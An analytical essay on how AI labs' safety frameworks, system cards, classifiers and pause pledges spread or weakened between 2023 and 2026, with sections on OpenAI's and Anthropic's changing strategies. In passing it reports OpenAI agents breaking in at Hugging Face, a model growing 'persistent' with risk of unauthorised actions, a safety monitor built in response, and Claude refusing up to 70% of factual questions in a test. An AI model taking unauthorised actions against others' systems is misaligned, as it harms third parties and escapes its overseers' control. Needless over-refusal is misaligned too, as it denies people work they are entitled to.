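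The pressure also had limits. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, including Mistral and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the twelve companies that did publish one is Chinese. This is a serious gap if the race to the top has to include every lab near the frontier, since DeepSeek showed how quickly a Chinese company could catch up.

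### Practices that began elsewhere

Some of the safety practices that labs adopted did not start at Anthropic. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed in 2018. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, half a year before Anthropic published its scaling policy. OpenAI had also let outside experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Other labs later did much the same, which shows that rivals can copy a safety practice from each other even if no specialist safety lab started it.

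It is hard to say whether Anthropic or OpenAI led the other on filters against bioweapon help, because both companies were getting close to the same danger at the same time and both had promised to act on it. In early 2025, Anthropic published research on classifiers, small models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. It deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May to satisfy its own scaling policy. In its review, Anthropic noted that some other companies had since built similar defences. But OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological and chemical requests on o3 and o4-mini in April.

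These filters are the best evidence that the frameworks had an effect. They cost money to run (an early version of Anthropic's added about 24% to the computing needed for each answer), and they annoy customers when they block legitimate biologists. A lab that cared only about sales would probably not have built filters this strong.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results on 27 August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including attacks and weapons, but that OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but got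 more answers wrong.

Each company thus told the public where its competitor did better, which companies in any industry rarely do. The exercise was still modest, because it covered models already on sale and could not have stopped a launch. Relations between the two companies were also poor. At the start of that month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it still allowed access for safety tests.

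### How well did companies keep their promises?

Three scoring projects have tried to measure this, and they give quite different impressions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closest to checking whether companies kept their promises. They split the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reports the results of its safety tests. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for a public document from the company that would justify a yes. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

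OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta scored 67% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%. xAI was not in the study because it had never signed.

The scores for individual promises reveal more than the ranking. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since these reports are also advertising. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

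The study's scores reflect what companies were willing to disclose more than what they did, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights. Some of the commitments were also so vague that almost any effort would satisfy them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators.

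*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers harder disclosures, such as where a model's training data came from and how much computing power went into it. The 13 companies it scored averaged about 41 out of 100, down from an average of 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

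Part of this fall comes from the index itself. The team rewrote its questions for 2025, set a higher bar for several of them and added companies with low scores. The drop in cooperation is harder to attribute to these changes. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report on themselves, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, even though it hopes to lead by example, so the team had to collect the company's information for it.

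Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five big developers in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, all ranked in the middle of the table. They suggested that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If that's right, public rankings can get the worst performers to improve to the average but give companies little reason to go higher.

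The harshest marks come from the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Plans for preventing a global catastrophe, July 2026 |
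|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |

The grades depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action and that several of the panel's members share its worries. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release open models, because their customers add the safety controls. A less worried panel would surely have given higher marks, but it would probably have ranked the companies in a similar order, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also lead Meta in the study of the White House promises, and xAI is at the bottom of the transparency index.

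The order of the grades gives some support to the idea that Anthropic leads on safety, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI counts against the idea that others follow. xAI could have followed the rest of the industry's example when it started in 2023, yet three years later its grades had fallen.

### Missing reports and shorter tests

In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had examined the model, without naming them, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, Fortune (2025) reported.

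A spokesperson told TIME that Google was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that the testers had included Britain's AI Security Institute. Google had also labelled the March version experimental, but that is a weak excuse because anyone could use the model. A better defence is that Google's promises set no date for publishing a report. Google arguably kept its promises as written, but it left the public without the information in the weeks when it mattered most.

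xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described. Safety researchers at rival labs complained in public, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

Public criticism from competitors may have pushed xAI to publish the card, which would fit the idea of a race to the top. But EU regulation could also explain it, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. xAI has continued to publish cards since then. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. The Grok 4.20 card has no test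 of whether the model could automate AI research, a capability that the other leading labs treat as one of the main dangers.

OpenAI's safety reporting also had gaps. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A day later it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, it could keep this promise and still release a model without a system card by classifying it as non-frontier.

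The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled finding some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. For o3, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but METR said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

OpenAI answered that it now tested more efficiently. Because reasoning models improve often, sometimes without a big new training run, the company had built automated tests that could keep pace and reserved slower, expert-led studies for the most important questions. This is reasonable for dangers that somebody has already thought of, which automated tests are good at checking for. But the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to find the others, and the update that made GPT-4o flatter users,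 which OpenAI released that same April, had passed the company's automated tests.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so this practice no longer depends on a race to the top among labs. Google and xAI could not now lawfully release such a model before publishing its report, as they did in 2025.

### What if a rival cuts corners?

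In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying that it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

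There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If two models could both help a terrorist make a pathogen and only one has a filter, the terrorist will use the other. Relaxing the filter would then add little risk, while keeping it costs the company money and turns away legitimate biologists.

This argument works for misuse, because a criminal needs only one unguarded model. It works badly for the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because each poorly controlled model adds a new risk, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer. OpenAI's third condition should rule out an adjustment in such a case, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met, while competing with its rivals.

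Anthropic had included a similar exception in its policy before OpenAI did, by October 2024 at the latest. In February 2026, it rewrote its commitments so that a pause would depend much more on what competitors did. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges. Its reviewers saw the same pattern across the industry, in which a developer need not follow its own rules strictly if its rivals are laxer. Unlike the letter grades, this finding doesn't depend on the panel's sympathies, because readers can check it in the frameworks themselves.

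The labs copied each other's safety commitments, and later the exception that lets a lab weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. If every lab has this exception, one defector can lower the standard for all of them. There is no public record of OpenAI having used its clause, so the damage so far is to the credibility of its promise, since rivals can see that OpenAI may not keep its safeguards for long if they weaken theirs.

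### The practices that did not spread

Most of the leading American labs adopted safety frameworks, system cards and filters that block help with bioweapons. Other practices hardly spread. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company got a truly independent review of its safety tests. Many outside testers are paid by the developer or can't publish freely. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial compares novices who attempt a dangerous task with the AI's help to a separate group who attempt it without, and it is the most direct way to find out whether the model makes the task easier.

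Anthropic gave a reason for this in its review. It had supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such trials finish. A lab that waited for the results each time would release models far more slowly than its competitors.

Cost and visibility explain most of the pattern. A small team can write a framework in a few months, and journalists notice if a company doesn't have one. Securing model weights against a foreign intelligence service is enormously expensive, and outsiders can't see whether a company has done it. In its review, Anthropic cited a study by the research institute RAND that called the highest level of such security "currently not possible". A company that pays for this security gets little public credit, so reputation can't drive a race to the top in it. The bioweapon filters are the main exception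 because they are expensive, though outsiders can test them fairly easily.

A lab can also adopt a framework without being constrained much, because it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, five of them from 2026. Many of those changes may have been improvements, but they still make it hard for a competitor or a government to rely on any one version.

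This partly supports and partly undermines the theory of a race to the top. Amodei expected companies to respond to pressure, and they did where outsiders could apply it. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened their pledges to pause. The pause was the most demanding promise in Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic had counted on it to make companies solve the safety problem.

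The forecast that a safety-focused lab could lead its rivals to match its practices was partly correct. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's soon enough for its example to be a plausible cause, although METR and the summits also contributed. Most other labs adopted them when governments set a deadline. Labs have a poor record of keeping to the practices when doing so would have delayed a launch.

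Laws have made the less demanding practices harder to abandon. The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 both call for capability thresholds much like those in the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets both sets of rules, and it keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would shape laws. This has worked better than its hope that companies would hold each other to the standard, although the laws do not include the pause.

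### Examiners inside the labs

One of the more demanding practices began to spread in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, in "An update on independent evaluators", Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

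A month later, in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is the quickest case of one lab matching another since the first frameworks, and the practice is risky for a lab because an examiner with an employee's access may find something embarrassing. It is hard to credit Anthropic alone for the match, because both companies had signed the White House accord in September, which committed them to hiring outside auditors. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic had begun before then, so the accord can't explain everything Anthropic did, but it may well explain OpenAI's timing.

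It is less certain how much the examiners can tell the public. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in that study, and OpenAI's right to ask for delays could matter a great deal if the findings concern a model about to launch. Unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their examiners, both labs chose theirs, and either could presumably end the arrangement.

Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) also promised to hire auditors, but the accord doesn't require them to give the auditors the same access as an employee or the right to publish. If the three companies grant these anyway, Anthropic's example will be a more likely reason than the government's request.

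## How did OpenAI change its strategy?

OpenAI loosened its earlier limits for several years before it let in outside examiners. In 2023 it wanted powerful models to require licences, kept its model weights secret and capped its investors' returns. By the end of 2025 it had given up all three positions. In 2026 it paused some of its training and asked the other labs to agree on limits.

| Subject | Earlier position | Later position |
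|---|---|---|
| Path to AGI | One decisive moment (no date given) | A series of steadily more useful systems (by February 2023) |
| Regulation | Licences for the most capable models (May 2023) | No government approval before release (May 2025) |
| Model weights | Closed (from 2020) | Two open-weight models (August 2025) |
| Ownership | Capped returns (from 2019) | Ordinary shares (October 2025) |
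| Pace | Continuous release, unless the balance of risks shifted (February 2023) | Pauses, and a proposal for shared limits (August to November 2026) |

### One moment or a series of steps?

In its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems".

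How a lab should behave depends on whether AGI comes in one jump or in steps. If it comes in one jump, nothing beforehand resembles it, so a lab can only rehearse by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. If it comes in steps, the case for iterative deployment applies. OpenAI compared the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test and used this difference to explain the disagreement over it. People who expected a jump thought the release was harmful, while people who expected steps saw it as a chance to learn. That explanation oversimplifies the disagreement, because someone who expects smooth progress can still object to ChatGPT for speeding up a race.

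OpenAI did not say when it had changed its mind, but it had done so at least two years earlier. In a February 2023 text for OpenAI, Altman already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". Later experience with ChatGPT may have made the company more confident in this view, but can't have been the original reason for it.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In the March 2025 statement, OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example of its old thinking. It had withheld the language model in 2019, a decision it now described as "outsized caution" that made sense only if AGI would come as a sudden jump.

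Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had worked on the GPT-2 release and publicly objected to OpenAI's account of it. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage said that "none of it" depended on expecting a jump.

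The documents from 2019 mostly support him. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's February announcement, explained that people could use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale. It never mentioned AGI. OpenAI published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, called this "an experiment", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It had no plan yet for further stages. In May, it announced "staged release", along with a version almost three times as large as the first, so that people could study the effects of each release before the next.

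By August OpenAI had results from outside researchers. In one group of readers, 72% found articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Software for detecting the model's writing was right only about 90% to 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low. More than five groups had also told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, which weakened the case for withholding it. OpenAI released the next larger version that month and the full model in November. One reason it gave for releasing the full model was that readers had found its writing only slightly more credible than the previous version's, rating it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

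OpenAI released GPT-2 through iterative deployment, and did so more carefully than it did later. It waited about three months between stages and let outsiders study the larger versions before releasing them to the public. Altman's 2023 plan named no waiting period.

OpenAI has a better case on whether the caution was necessary. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release of GPT-2 had not been very useful because the model was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. According to CSET, independent researcher Conor Leahy announced that he had copied the model and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. By 2024, anyone could train a model of this class for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, concluded that a person can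 be right about a coming danger and still get the timing wrong.

The company was also right that GPT-2's release was partly practice for releasing more powerful models. In November 2019 it called the process a "test case" for "developers of future powerful models". But such practice makes sense whether stronger models arrive suddenly or gradually, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier caution rested on a mistake about AGI.

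Brundage cared about the history because of what it implied for later releases. He thought that, under the approach in the statement, safety concerns would be treated as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and OpenAI would otherwise "just keep shipping". Over the next few months, OpenAI shortened its safety tests and released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease, which partly supported his view. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a more technical objection. He told Nolan that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions.

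### From licences to a light touch

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider licensing and testing requirements for AI models above a capability threshold. He suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. Later that month he, Brockman and Sutskever published a note on governing superintelligence. They wanted strict oversight of the most powerful systems and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", according to The Decoder.

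On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies had to get government approval before releasing powerful models. He asked for a light federal framework instead of many state laws. He had begun to move in this direction by July 2024, when he wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI (reported in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). He had mainly presented regulation as protection against AI itself in 2023, but by 2025 he was treating too much of it as a risk that could make the US lose to China.

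OpenAI could answer that it had always wanted strict rules only for the strongest systems. In November 2025 it still made that distinction, asking for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on AI about as capable as the systems of the time, and for close cooperation with governments if superintelligence came quickly. But the models of 2025 were much more capable than GPT-4, which senators had in mind in 2023. In July 2025, two months after Altman's second testimony, OpenAI began treating one of its products as "High" risk for biological weapons. If a licensing threshold made sense in 2023, models were closer to it in 2025, or past it.

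In 2023, critics suspected OpenAI of supporting licences out of self-interest, because licences would have kept out smaller competitors. There is no proof that this was Altman's motive, and he told senators that the rules should spare small companies. By 2025, licences would have slowed OpenAI's own releases, and the company also needed the goodwill of a White House that disliked regulation. Altman justified the company's change of position by citing competition. He did not claim that the danger had shrunk, although two years without a catastrophe could have been a reason to relax. The change followed the interests of OpenAI and the administration more than any new evidence about safety.

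### Publishing the weights again

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model for almost six years. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it had built the model. In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in its early years, because a sufficiently powerful AI would be too dangerous to give away.

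On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed. On 5 August, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone modify them and build products on them. OpenAI said it wanted to make AI widely accessible, and Altman said he wanted people to build on American models based on democratic values.

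Criminals can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI tested the danger by doing this itself, training the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The model still did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. That is good evidence that this particular release was fairly safe, and such a test would have been a reasonable condition for open release in 2023 too.

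The timing suggests that DeepSeek was the main reason for the change. Developers who wanted an open model were turning to Chinese ones, and OpenAI had none to offer them. DeepSeek's R1 also weakened the safety argument against releasing weights, because withholding them protects the public less once a rival has published a similar model.

Iterative deployment works less well with open weights. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI could replace it within a day. OpenAI can't replace a model that others run on their own computers, or see how they use it. For gpt-oss, it gave up most of the "tight feedback loop" that it had given as the safety argument for releasing models at all.

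### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2017 Altman said OpenAI did not "ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* later quoted against him. In 2019 OpenAI created a company under the non-profit to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

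In February 2023 Altman presented OpenAI's capped-profit structure as a safety measure. He argued that without a cap, the company might be tempted to chase unlimited profits and risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI's non-profit could override commercial interests and cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

Some outsiders doubted that the non-profit was really in charge. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman's team would "effectively have to hand over control" to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid its investment with a profit. In November 2023 the non-profit's board used its legal power to fire Altman, but employees and investors forced it to take him back within five days.

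In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The non-profit would have become a wealthy charity and lost control of the company. In April 2025 former employees and outside experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter against the plan. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, and that building AGI was only one means to that end. They also quoted an earlier statement by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

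In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, following talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the restructuring. OpenAI completed it on 28 October and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

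Altman said a cap on returns had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. This argument has merit, since a cap matters most for a company that might capture a large part of the world economy. But it doesn't address his own 2023 argument that unlimited returns tempt a company to take dangerous risks, a temptation that competition makes stronger.

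OpenAI's need for tens of billions of dollars explains the change better. SoftBank, its largest new investor, could have cut its investment by at least $10 billion if the restructuring had not happened by the end of 2025. The non-profit seems to have kept control because of the attorneys general rather than the company's own view of safety. In an August 2026 interview, Altman warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). The cap had been one of OpenAI's protections against becoming such a company.

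### Two pauses in training

OpenAI had already written in its November 2025 recommendations that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI came closer to improving itself. It also wanted the labs to share ways to reduce racing, but it did not offer to slow its own development.

OpenAI's strategy became more specific on 8 June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Altman and Pachocki also thought that AI might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would speed up the development that the organisation might have to slow.

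OpenAI first slowed down on its own that August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Liu (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI then resumed some of the work but left its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI also built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The system added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

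In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for release (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had not yet balanced this against the risk of it taking unauthorised actions.

Some sceptics quoted by Liu thought that a safety pause was good marketing, or a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders could hardly tell such a pause from a sincere one. OpenAI also stood to gain if every lab slowed down, because it was falling behind commercially. Its revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion.

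That motive can't easily explain why OpenAI paused alone. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) says Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. OpenAI therefore risked falling further behind. The pauses also came soon after specific, embarrassing failures. Of all OpenAI's changes since 2023, they are the clearest response to evidence, though OpenAI first paused only after a break-in at another company.

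### A limit without a number

Altman wanted the other labs to join in. In September he told Oreskovic that the industry should put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, with the United States in the lead.

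On 22 November, Pachocki proposed measuring the common limit by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of two means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, and lower is better. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has been below 0.8 since GPT-6, according to Su (2026), in the Chinese outlet Huxiu. At about 0.76, researchers saw a model solve one difficult mathematics problem after another. Pachocki expected abilities that nobody could yet foresee to appear at around 0.70 to 0.68.

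On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should promise the same.

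Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh but fair to the proposal as written, because somebody other than the labs needs to decide when a limit can move.

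Su notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs, which train and test on different texts, and that they may miss what a model gains from later training. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was not sure perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because labs now get much more out of the same chips.

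Some of Su's critics suspected OpenAI of proposing shared limits to gain time. OpenAI may well benefit from the limits, but it also published figures that Pachocki admitted would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". If OpenAI had only wanted to slow its rivals, it could have made the proposal without publishing them.

The idea dated back to February 2023, when Altman suggested that the most advanced labs might one day agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and that there should be public standards for when to stop a training run. OpenAI later campaigned for light rules, then returned to its earlier position with much stronger models and less time to work out the details.

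### What happened to the promise about racing?

In 2023, Altman promised to change OpenAI's release plans if they came to mean "accelerating an unsafe race". By then, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had already declared a race, in which Microsoft was using OpenAI's model. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after publishing the promise and kept releasing stronger models for more than three years.

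OpenAI's promise is too vague to score. The company was the only judge of whether the benefits still outweighed the harms, so nobody can prove that it broke its word. When it did change its plans in 2026, it cited break-ins and hacking ability. The August pause affected training more than deployment, and Altman still expected to release new models soon. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September came closer to what he had promised.

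OpenAI now draws a different conclusion from the race. In 2023 Altman treated it as a reason OpenAI might have to change its own behaviour. In November 2026 he and Brockman argued that the labs needed shared rules so that careful ones would not fall behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This may be a realistic view of what one company can do, but it also means that OpenAI's restraint now depends partly on whether its rivals agree.

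The related forecast, that OpenAI would become more cautious as AGI approached, was **partly correct**. The company became less cautious in several ways during 2025, when its models were improving faster than before, but more cautious in 2026, after its agents attacked other people's computers.

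## How did Anthropic change its strategy?

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, which made it look more cautious than OpenAI. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, while OpenAI was moving towards limits. By then Anthropic had also gone from worrying about being ahead of its rivals to openly competing for first place.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

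In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, beat its rivals on most common benchmarks. This surprised people who thought the company had agreed never to sell the best model on the market. Later Claude models also took the lead, and in June 2026 Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's public index.

There is little written evidence for such an agreement. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it left some research unpublished because it did not want to speed up AI capabilities, but it did not apply this reasoning to which products it would sell. The same paragraph has better evidence. Anthropic wrote that it had begun releasing Claude, which it had held back in 2022, because the "gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. This suggests that in early 2023 the company treated being far ahead as a reason not to release a model, though it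 did not say that it always would.

Some people say they heard much more in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, according to people who read a comment of his that is no longer online. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke with Amodei in October 2022 and came away with the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones. Ruben Bloom, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls employees saying in 2022 that there was less reason to worry about Anthropic because it "commits to not push the frontier".

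Some Anthropic employees later replied that this was never an explicit commitment, and at most described what the company was trying to do at the time. Outside defenders add that critics have treated one offhand sentence as a vow, when a "wish" is a motive and not a plan. They are right about the sentence, but that doesn't explain what Moskovitz and Gwern took from their conversations with Amodei. The two are very different people, and it would be odd for both to have misunderstood him in the same way. The misunderstanding would also have helped Anthropic recruit and raise money among people who feared a race.

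No contract or recording is public, so nobody can show whether Amodei made a promise, described an intention or expressed himself badly. Anthropic changed its behaviour without announcing a change of policy. It was under commercial pressure, because customers have little reason to pay for the second-best model and Anthropic needed their money to build the frontier models it wanted to study.

### A promise to stop

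By the time Anthropic released Claude 3, its staff were citing the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as the reason to trust the company. That month Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, described a strategy in which Anthropic would write commitments that would prevent a catastrophe and then "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP".

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined an RSP as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought a catastrophe would be much less likely if most developers adopted good RSPs, but it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

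Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the standard for the models of 2023. ASL-3 was stricter and applied to models that might, for example, help people with modest resources make a chemical or biological weapon. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would be like. In the 2023 text, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards were late.

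In its February 2026 review, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had expected the policy to reduce risk, and assessed each of them.

| What Anthropic expected | Its own assessment |
|---|---|
| Staff would build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them | It worked |
| Rivals would adopt similar policies, which might later inform laws | It worked |
| When a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act | It mostly did not work |
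| Governments would help by the time the safeguards became too hard for one company | It had not worked so far |

The second mark is a little generous, since METR and the summits also helped to spread the frameworks.

### Did the policy produce better safeguards?

Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that the new model was too weak to help with weapons. The safeguards included the classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers.

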